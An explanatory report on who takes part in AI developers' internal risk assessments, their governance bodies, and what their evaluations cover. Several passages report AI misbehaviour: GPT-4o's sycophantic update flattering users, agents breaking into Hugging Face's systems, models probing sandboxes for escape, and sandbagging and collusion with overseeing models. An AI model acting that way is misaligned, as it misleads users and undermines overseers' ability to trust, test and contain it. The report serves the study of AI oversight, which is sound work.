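# Who takes part in AI developers' own risk assessments, and what their internal evaluations cover

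## What is a developer's own risk assessment, and who could take part in it?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, assess the risks of those models themselves. Their staff list possible harms, test the model for some of them and judge whether the results are acceptable. They then publish an account of the work, usually in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. Outsiders sometimes take part, but the developers hold most of the privileged information, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Developers also decide who gets access to their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

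The procedure comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into five stages, following the general standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In planning, an organisation sets the scope of the work and the amount of risk it will accept. In risk identification, which ISO defines as "finding, recognising and describing risks", it decides which possible harms to examine. In analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. In evaluation, it compares that estimate with the limit it set in planning, and in mitigation it reduces the risk and assesses it again until the result is acceptable. AI researchers use "evaluation" more loosely, for any test of a model, and the rest of this report uses the word that way.

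A stakeholder is anyone who affects an AI system or is affected by it. ISO's guidance on AI risk lists customers, suppliers, end users, regulators, civil society organisations, affected communities and society at large. *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), a guide from the business consultancy BSR, distinguishes people whose rights a product could directly harm from organisations that only know or care about them. Affected people, in this sense, are those who bear a system's effects, whether or not they use it.

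### One release, step by step

Suppose that a company is preparing to release a general-purpose chatbot, which answers questions, searches the web and summarises documents. One early customer is a city welfare office, where caseworkers will paste claimants' files into the chatbot and read the summary instead of the file. The claimants will never use it. (The company, the office and their figures are imaginary.)

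The company begins by choosing which harms to examine. Its safety staff know how earlier models misbehaved and which abilities have grown since. Product staff know which features will ship and which customers have signed contracts, and the lawyers know which failures would break the law. Probably none of them knows which step in growing a dangerous virus stops most amateurs, so the company also needs a virologist. The caseworkers know that late in the afternoon, with thirty files to go, nobody checks a summary against the original. The claimants know how much harm an error can do, because one missing line about a disability exemption can mean a month without rent money. A regulator, who hears complaints about many companies, may have seen the same failure in another product. Ziosi and colleagues describe one established method for gathering such knowledge, the Structured What-If Technique,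 in which a group works through set prompts, such as timing or amount, and asks what would follow if something went wrong there. Which harms the group finds depends on who takes part, and harms it doesn't list won't have tests designed for them.

If omissions from summaries do make the list, someone has to turn the worry into a measurement, perhaps a test on 500 invented files, each with an answer key of the facts that a summary must keep. The company's engineers know how to prompt a model so that it shows what it can do, which takes skill because small differences in prompting can change the results. They are less likely to know that real files are full of bad scans, misspellings and letters in three languages. Caseworkers know that, and claimants or welfare lawyers know which facts decide a case. Without their help, the engineers may end up scoring how well the summaries read instead of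 whether they keep those facts.

During testing, insiders can use versions of the model that lack its safety filters and can read the internal logs, access that outsiders rarely have. Outsiders can still do much of the testing. The virologist can join red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful or unintended behaviour, and the caseworkers can try the product on old files. Governments can test too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions pilots with state AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain.

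Someone must then judge whether the results are acceptable. For example, three summaries in every 100 might leave out a fact that changes what the claimant should receive. Older industries often use a fixed limit to decide whether a failure rate is too high. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. They set these out in a safety framework, their published policy on severe risks. A threshold for help with biological weapons doesn't help the staff decide how many lost exemptions are too many, so they compare the error rate with an alternative. Their judgment then depends heavily on which alternative they choose, since three in 100 looks good beside a tired caseworker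 who misses five but poor beside the previous model, which missed one. Statisticians can say how certain the figure is and product staff can put a value on the hours saved, but only the claimants can say how the three omissions affect their lives.

Next, the executives choose whether to release the chatbot, delay it, restrict it or add safeguards. They know what a delay would cost and have some idea of what competitors are about to do, and few outsiders could weigh these things for them. The caseworkers could tell them whether a warning on each summary would change anything, which it probably wouldn't for a caseworker with thirty files left. Claimants might ask for the simpler restriction that a person read every file containing an exemption, and a regulator could explain how the law applies to such an office.

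The last step is to report the results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that buyers and policymakers commonly rely on published results instead of running their own tests. So the welfare office needs to learn from the system card whether anyone tested the chatbot on files like its own. Once the product is in use, caseworkers and claimants will often notice failures before the company does, and the company's staff should return to the list of harms when they receive complaints.

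### First party and third party

In a first-party evaluation, a developer runs or reports a test of its own model. In a third-party evaluation, people outside the developer test the model or review the developer's work, with or without the developer's cooperation. The terms describe the tester's relation to the model, so one publication can contain both kinds. When a company publishes results for its own model alongside a rival's, Reuel and colleagues count the company's results for its own model as first-party and its results for the rival's model as third-party. They found 20 such publications.

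The virologist is a harder case, because the company pays her. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, would place her in between, as a contracted "second party". *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call such a consultant a third party, although her fee may mean that her work is not "external" oversight. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) requires only that assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on its face would admit a colleague from another department. She is a third party under the broad definition above, so the label alone is weak evidence of independence. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early "external" audits the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication, so these arrangements are worth checking when judging an assessor's independence.

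*FLARE-AI* brings together several arguments for outside testing: potential evaluators outside a company far outnumber those inside it, they bring perspectives and expertise that its staff lack, they have no conflict of interest, and they can respond quickly when a new problem appears. The quick response mostly begins at release, when outsiders can get hold of the product. But Reuel and colleagues stress that only developers can report with authority on some matters, such as where their training data came from or the working conditions of the people who moderate content. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended both internal and independent evaluations in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), partly because internal assessments give independent evaluators something to verify. Some developers have recently given outsiders access to their internal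 systems and documents, an arrangement known as embedded assessment.

### What "coverage" can mean

Critics often say an evaluation has poor coverage, which can mean four separate things. An assessment can do well on one and badly on another.

| Sense of coverage | Question | A possible gap in the chatbot's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Which harms do the tests look for? | Staff test for insults and for help with weapons, but not for omissions |
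| Groups of people | Whose language, circumstances and interests do the tests reflect? | Every test file is in fluent English |
| Stages of development | At what points do staff test? | Staff test a checkpoint, a saved version from partway through training, and skip the version that goes on sale |
| Parts of the system | What exactly do staff test? | Staff test the model without the software that turns scanned letters into text |

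Reuel and colleagues use a list of seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and moderation. They cover only what they call the base level, meaning the properties a model has before anyone puts it to a particular use, and treat effects on people and society as a separate level. Engineers can count omissions in a model's summaries at the base level, but someone has to study the welfare office to learn whether it now refuses more claims.

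A system also includes parts that are not software. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third-party assessments focus on what models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do, with little attention to the company's risk governance or platform controls.

How much a company's evaluations cover is separate from how good they are. A company could cover many groups by testing in twenty languages, but ask only five careless questions in each, or it could test for a single harm very well. Poor technique can spoil even a well-chosen test. Ziosi and colleagues warn that staff may underestimate a model's abilities if they give it fewer attempts or weaker tools than customers will have. A company may also do careful work and describe it in two lines, so a reader who has only the system card cannot easily tell an omitted test from an unreported one.

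### From being told to sharing the decision

People can take part in an assessment to different degrees. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the classic account. Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen involvement in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods, ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and "therapy", only pass for participation. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear and speak, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reduces the scale to four modes for AI projects, in which a team consults stakeholders, includes them, collaborates with them or lets them own the process.

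People can be informed about a risk assessment, be consulted on it, carry out its tests or share in its decisions. The claimants are informed if the welfare office sends them a leaflet about the chatbot. They are consulted if the company asks about their worries but can ignore the answers. They share the decision if the company needs their agreement to set the pass mark or release the summary feature. Carrying out tests is hard to place on any ladder of participation, because a person can do this work with a great deal of influence or none. Arnstein found that officials in the housing programmes could employ poor residents at any of the eight rungs of her ladder, either to use their insight or to keep them quiet.

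Suppose the company hires one of the claimants as a red-teamer and pays her properly. The company asks her to try to make the chatbot insult her or encourage self-harm. Over two days she has forty conversations with it and finds three real faults. Any count of participants would include her as an affected person who took part. But she has no say in what is tested, and her instructions don't cover the harm she knows best, the missing exemption. When she mentions it to the session leader, the form has no box for it.

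Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI systems designed with stakeholders, and asked what was "on the table" for those stakeholders to decide. Stakeholders helped to shape a system's scope and purpose in only eight of the papers, and they couldn't rule out AI as the solution in any. These were mostly design projects, and they don't show what happens in safety testing at large developers. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which draws on a survey and interviews with practitioners, similarly found that companies mostly bring outsiders in to try prototypes, after management has fixed the objectives.

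A closed agenda also makes the information a company gets less reliable. Surveys in the 1960s repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein objected that most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a claimant who thinks the company can change only the chatbot's tone will limit their comments to that.

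This does not mean that every assessment should aim for the top of the ladder. Arnstein thought that informing people could be the most important first step, and the framework of Delgado and colleagues does not treat stakeholder ownership as the right goal for every project. According to *Reality Check* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ties the degree of involvement to how much harm a project could do. That seems sensible, but it requires someone to estimate the harm before knowing whom to ask about it.

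### Better knowledge, and fairness to those who bear the risk

Two reasons for participation recur in this literature. One is that participants improve the assessment because they know things that the staff do not. In Arnstein's example from Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions. The other reason is fairness, since people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether others impose it on them, even if they add nothing to the analysis.

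Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, test both reasons on a related question, whether experts or affected people should decide which norms an AI system follows. They are cautious about the instrumental reason, which its defenders sometimes support with Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem holds that a majority of a large electorate is almost certainly right if each voter judges independently and is more often right than wrong. Those conditions rarely hold, and experts could form an electorate of their own. The theorem would be irrelevant to a risk assessment anyway, because claimants would contribute particular facts, which one well-informed person can supply, and nobody should estimate the chatbot's omission rate by having them vote.

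The fairness argument applies to questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as how many lost exemptions an hour of saved staff time is worth. Steingrüber and Baum explain that when nobody can prove a standard correct, supporters of democratic approaches hope to justify it politically, by giving everyone subject to it a say. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument still has gaps, because its supporters must show that an AI system's norms can coerce people, that this coercion would be illegitimate, and that a democratic procedure would solve the problem where expert judgement could not. They favour combining democratic procedures with expert judgement. The claimants have a stronger case for a say than ordinary users in at least one respect, since they cannot choose another welfare office, while a user who dislikes the chatbot can close it.

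The two reasons can lead a company to include different people. A company seeking knowledge should invite whoever knows most about what its staff are missing, such as the virologist, a caseworker and perhaps three claimants with complicated files. It can stop when new people have nothing new to tell. The virologist's knowledge is a strong reason to include her, but fairness gives her no special claim because she bears no more of the risk than anyone else. Fairness requires including the people who stand to lose, even those who would only repeat what others have said, and including them when the decision is made. Where a company cannot reach everyone, the UN's principles on business and human rights let it turn to independent experts or civil society organisations, as BSR explains. A welfare-rights charity that has handled thousands of appeals may know more about lost exemptions than any one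 claimant does. It is less clear whether the charity may accept a risk on the claimants' behalf, particularly if they had no part in choosing the charity.

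## Who inside the company finds and judges the risks?

Large developers have formal procedures for assessing severe risks. Their safety frameworks describe who proposes a risk, who tests for it and who can overrule whom. Everyday harms, such as a summary that leaves out a disability exemption, mostly go through ordinary product reviews, and the companies publish much less about these reviews.

### From threat model to release

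OpenAI staff start with a threat model, a description of how a new ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff draw on internal research and, where they think it appropriate, on academics, specialists, industry bodies and governments. A risk qualifies for full tracking only if staff can trace a plausible path to the harm and measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. And it must be severe, which for OpenAI means that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

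OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records. Two years later it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, sits above the testers. It approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

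Four directors originally led that committee, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, who therefore helped oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance, and OpenAI agreed. Altman left the committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter became chair, and the committee gained authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release.

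It is less clear how often a case gets that far. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it reaches customers. But it says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, and doesn't specify which ones. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new model, Astra, had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks and that OpenAI was revising the framework.

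Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these reports also explain why the company decided to go ahead. They distinguish the overall risk from the marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's models add to the risk already posed by other companies' models. If the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

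The Trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their main power is to elect company directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. These powers let the Trust question the company's reasoning but don't give it a general veto over releases.

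Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Internal bodies such as the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan. According to the technical report on the company's Gemini 2.5 models, the people who run "assurance evaluations" are separate from those who develop the model. The evaluators keep their test questions secret from the developers and share only general findings, so that nobody can train the model to pass those particular questions.

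None of the three companies routinely publishes the votes and dissents in these bodies or the advice that executives rejected. OpenAI, for example, says that its leadership may reject a recommendation, but not how often it has. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. The median score for governance was 20%, and they found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. They scored written commitments, so a low score could reflect a thin document rather than poor practice. They also found that a company that matched the best governance commitment of any competitor on every criterion would score 75%, so many of the commitments missing from a typical framework have already been made by another developer.

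### What only insiders can see

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made an early case for internal testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), writing that there is "no substitute" for it. They argued that a company's researchers understand how the model was designed and have deeper access to it than outsiders get through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model.

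This access matters most before there is a product to test, because an evaluator who arrives two weeks before release is too late to test the model during training or influence how it is trained. Shevlane and colleagues propose that staff examine smaller models for early warnings and forecast what the next training run will produce, then test the new model at intervals as it trains. If they find a dangerous ability, they can pause the run, change the data or the training method, or settle for a weaker model.

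Some thresholds would be very hard to judge without inside information. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Applying this test requires knowing how they worked then and how they use the model now.

Insiders can also work quickly and keep secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. OpenAI runs automated tests that it can repeat for each release, and occasionally checks them with slower, deeper studies. There is good reason to limit access to some material. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the developer's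 safeguards, and detailed results of a weapons test could be dangerous if they leaked. Employees can examine such material inside the company's existing security system.

Insiders sometimes find faults that nobody outside could have noticed. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic changed its procedures and concluded that the fault had posed minimal risk, but readers had to rely on the company's own judgment for that conclusion.

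### Judging an employer's product

Finding a serious risk can be very expensive for the company. If OpenAI's staff conclude that a model has reached a "Critical" level, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The staff who reach that conclusion may own shares in the company and work closely with the colleagues whose project they are stopping. Shevlane and colleagues recognized part of this problem and advised developers not to promise customers or investors firm release dates. Of the 21 people who wrote that paper, 13 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the early case for internal testing also came largely from insiders. That doesn't make their argument about access wrong, but the argument covers only who can see the evidence and leaves open who should judge it.

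Incentives matter more when a test has no clear pass mark, because a tester who wants a certain answer has more room to reach it. The companies' hardest decisions are of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet new laws, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Staff then add evidence from experts and other tests and come to a "holistic judgment". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

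Both companies have sometimes leaned towards caution in such cases. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. By November 2026 OpenAI had paused some internal training and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't decide every case. However, OpenAI tightened its rules after an incident in July in which its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff learned from the attack that they had relied too heavily on sandboxing, the practice of confining a model to a sealed-off computer environment.

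Companies can also protect employees who disagree. In March 2026 Anthropic published an anti-retaliation policy that added channels for reporting possible breaches of its safety rules and a way to ask about them informally. Such a policy helps employees who believe the company has broken a rule, but it is less useful when they think a permitted decision is a bad one, as happened at OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

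### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The following week it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of its mistakes that is unusually frank about how the company had weighed its evidence.

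The update had gone through the usual checks. Automated tests measured conversation quality and abilities such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests checked for dangerous answers. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of users who kept the old one. The results were good. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured it.

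The company had favourable numbers, but a few testers were uneasy. It chose to rely on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added a signal to the update's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then measured much the same thing as the ratings, whether users liked the answers. People often like being flattered, so a model that had learned to flatter them would probably do well on both. The testers' impression was vague, but it didn't depend on users' approval, so it deserved more weight than it got.

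Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an early trial phase for volunteer users.

It is hard to tell from one case how far a company should trust such hunches. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about releases that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about every second release, a rule that lets them block a launch would cause many needless delays, and people would soon ignore it. Still, the case is evidence that inside knowledge is not enough, because OpenAI released the update even though some of its own people had the right suspicion.

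### An internal auditor

Most large banks and listed companies employ internal auditors to check whether the company's rules and controls work. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI developers. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a separate safety-testing team that would test models and report to the company's leaders. An internal auditor would check whether the testing and the decisions that follow are reliable, and would report directly to the board.

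To be independent, auditors would work apart from both the product teams and the safety teams and have no incentives tied to a launch. An engineer who moved from a safety team into audit would have to wait before auditing controls she had helped design. Auditors would in principle see everything they needed, including board minutes, incident records and test results, and could interview staff. They could examine the most sensitive files in a "clean room", a closed computer environment from which nobody can copy anything. If the company still withheld technical evidence, the auditors would have to state that they could give only limited assurance.

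An audit begins with a register of risks. In the sample register that Gomez and colleagues made up, one entry is "Dangerous capability evaluation fails to identify material capability", meaning that a test misses something dangerous the model can do. They rate this risk at 10, compared with 15 for the theft of model weights by a foreign state, and mark it as rising. The column for the date of the last assessment is blank. In their sample plan, the auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests for cyberattack abilities, reading the methods and results and interviewing the people who ran the tests.

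Gomez and colleagues also suggest that auditors check whether any release went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. At OpenAI in May 2025, that check might have found the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, if someone had written them down. It would have come too late to stop the release, since even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks and the update was live for three days. An auditor is better placed to notice when a company has overridden its testers on several launches in a row, and to tell the board.

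Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may feel the company is still judging its own work, and that auditors who look only at governance can miss technical failures. Such failures were missed at Equifax, the American credit agency, which had documented its risks and procedures but left known security holes open before a data breach in 2017. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have a chief auditor inside the company bring in outside specialists for particular reviews. Few developers have committed even to the basic version of the proposal. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

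### When models do part of the judging

Developers now use their own models for some of this work. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes in which it trains new ones. The models try to reach the live internet or contact other agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the software that was testing that same model. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card that a model with bad aims could influence the measurement of its own abilities. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It noted that its own models had made the ratings.

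Some of these uses are more worrying than others. If a model breaks out of a sandbox, engineers can confirm the escape from network records, so it matters little whether a person or a model found the hole. A model's report that there is no hole is less reliable, because the model may have searched badly or held back on purpose. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance in tests and lists it among the abilities the company is studying. The same list includes the possibility of a model colluding with the models that oversee it.

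Ratings are harder to check than escapes, because no record can establish whether Claude "led" a piece of research or only did most of the routine work. A model acting as judge has no shares or promotion at stake, so it lacks some of the motives that could bias an employee. But if the company trained the judge and the model under test with similar data and methods, they may share blind spots, and the judge will tend to miss the faults the company most needs to find. A second model used to check the first would need checking too. Gomez and colleagues mention a similar worry about an "infinite regress" in automated auditing, where the audit tools themselves need oversight. A simpler safeguard is for people to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, and for the company to publish how often the two sets of ratings disagree.

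## Which risks do developers' own evaluations cover?

Evaluators, whether people or models, can judge only the harms that someone decided to test for. Outsiders rarely see a company's internal list of harms, so researchers infer it from safety frameworks and from release reports, which include system cards, technical papers and blog posts. They have mostly used release reports to study everyday social harms and frameworks to study catastrophic ones.

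### Social impacts in release reports

Reuel and colleagues carried out the first large study of what release reports contain about social impacts. From July to October 2025, they gathered the reports that developers had published with 186 model releases. They then searched for evaluations published elsewhere and found another 248 sources, mainly research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of these, developers produced 17, and 20 contained results from both.

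Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of seven kinds of social impact. A company that published nothing about bias, for example, got 0. It got 1 for writing "we check for bias", and 2 if it added a result, such as a score on a named benchmark. To get 3, it had to describe the test well enough for a reader to understand the result in context or repeat the work. The rules for environmental impact and financial cost were slightly more lenient, because a company could get 1 by naming its chips or training time, from which a reader might estimate either. When two volunteers independently scored the same item, their scores matched exactly in 85% of cases and were within one point in 96%.

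First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Much of the difference comes from release reports that did not address some categories at all. Across 186 release reports and seven categories, 873 of the 1,302 scores were zero.

| Kind of social impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
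| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental impact | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

A paper that tested several models counts several times in the last column. Developers most often reported on sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, but half the reports had nothing on it. Only 15 reports (8.06%) mentioned the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues would also have given a zero to any company that openly admitted to skipping an evaluation, but they never had to.

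Developers' scores differed widely. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven categories, Meta's 1.18, Cohere's 1.00, OpenAI's 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and Mistral's 0.32. Eleven developers, including xAI and Tencent, scored zero in every category. Individual developers' scores also varied between categories. Meta's environmental reporting averaged 2.75, which raised its overall average considerably, while Anthropic scored 1.33 for sensitive content and zero for both environmental impact and labour. Some of these figures are based on very few releases, eight for Meta and three for xAI, so one unusually thorough report could change a developer's position.

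Developers report less than they did in 2022, most clearly on the environment. The average environmental score was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average across all seven categories fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the following quarter. Developers reported more on bias, sensitive content and privacy in that quarter, but the environmental score fell again and the labour score stayed at zero.

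The recovery is uncertain because it rests on 11 models, compared with 22 in the previous quarter, and because the mix of developers releasing models changes each quarter. The early high point is just as uncertain because it rests on four models. The long decline is better supported because Reuel and colleagues also found it when they followed individual developers from one release to the next. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent model. The search ended in October 2025, so the study cannot show whether the recovery continued into 2026.

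### Is the comparison with outsiders fair?

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, but the two averages treat missing evaluations differently. Every release report received a score in all seven categories, including a zero wherever the developer had published nothing. Third-party evaluations entered the data only if a search found them, so the absence of a university study on privacy, for example, did not count as a zero.

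For example, suppose ten developers each release a model. Four of them report privacy evaluations that score 2 each, and the other six don't mention privacy. The developers' average is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. Outsiders then study privacy in four of the same ten models, and their studies also score 2 each. The outsiders' average is 8 divided by 4, or 2.0, because the six models they didn't study are left out of the calculation. Both groups have covered the same number of models in the same detail, but the outsiders' score is two and a half times as high.

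The study's appendices allow an estimate of how much this matters. Release reports alone average about 0.56. Without the zeros, the average is about 1.7, based on the 429 scores where a developer reported something. That is still well below 2.64, but the gap shrinks from nearly two points to about one.

Evaluations that developers published after release provide a second check. The headline figure of 0.77 is higher than 0.56 apparently because it also includes 191 scores for these later evaluations. Those scores must have averaged a little over 2 for the two figures to be consistent. Like outsiders' evaluations, the later evaluations were included only where they existed. So when developers publish a separate evaluation, they describe it in nearly as much detail as outsiders do.

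In their results for individual developers, Reuel and colleagues give developers a zero for any category they don't report on, and outsiders a zero for any category in which they found no third-party study. On that basis, outsiders average 2.11 for Google's models, against 1.30 for Google's own reports, and 1.66 for Anthropic's models, against 0.51 for Anthropic's own reports. Outsiders still score higher, but this method favours them in another way, because it compares one company's reports with the combined output of everyone who studied its models. For less popular models the result can reverse. The Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 0.86 for its own reporting on its one model in the study, while outsiders scored 0.43.

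Reuel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for differences between developers, countries, years and types of organisation. They estimated that the odds of a higher score were about nine times lower for first-party than third-party results on financial cost, and about a hundred times lower on unequal performance. These adjustments can't correct for how unreported evaluations were recorded in the data. In the main text, they claim that the gap persists in all seven categories, but the appendix shows no clear difference for labour, which had no third-party results to compare.

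Two other choices favoured outsiders. Reuel and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers from outsiders, and reviewers expect a full account of methods. A paper about bias also has twenty pages to cover the subject, while a system card may cover it in one paragraph among dozens of other tests. They also excluded tests that developers ran with bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, or Britain's AI Security Institute. This was reasonable, because these tests mostly concern risks such as biological weapons, which fall outside the seven categories, but it means the study can't be used to judge how much developers do with outsiders on severe risks.

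The scores measure how fully someone described an evaluation, so a poor evaluation can still score well. A test for gender bias that considers only men and women could score 3 despite missing non-binary people. A company that ran an excellent privacy test but kept the results to itself would score 0. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether the evaluations were sound, yet they describe third-party coverage as "more rigorous".

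The zeros still show what a customer can learn. A welfare office reading a system card can't use a privacy test that its supplier ran in secret, and a fairer comparison with universities wouldn't change that. Two thirds of the possible entries are blank, which is stronger evidence of a problem than the gap between the averages.

### Harms that companies can't measure and harms they don't report

When a company reports nothing about a harm, it may not know how to measure it, may have chosen not to, or may have measured it and kept the result private. To find out which, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop, evaluate or oversee AI models. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofit developers, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and further recommendations. Under the interview guide, interviewers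 were to show people charts of the reporting trends before asking them to explain those trends. People can usually think of an explanation for a chart, so the interviews suggest possible motives but can't show how common each one is.

Another way to tell the causes apart is to check whether anyone has already published a measurement. If a company reported a harm in 2022 and stopped in 2025, it probably still knows how to measure that harm.

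By that test, the fall in environmental reporting was largely a choice. Meta and others used to publish such figures. An employee of one company told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Emissions can be hard to calculate, though, because the emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on where the data centre is. Another interviewee complained that some suppliers of computing power won't even give the data centre's postcode. But a developer without that information can still report its hardware and energy use.

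One academic said bias depends so much on context that there were no evaluations for it. That can't be literally true, since outsiders had produced 465 results, although it is hard to test a general-purpose model for every group and every use. An employee who works on model design gave a different reason, saying the company downplayed bias "given the current political climate". Bias was also hard to measure in 2022, so that difficulty doesn't explain why Meta and others now report less.

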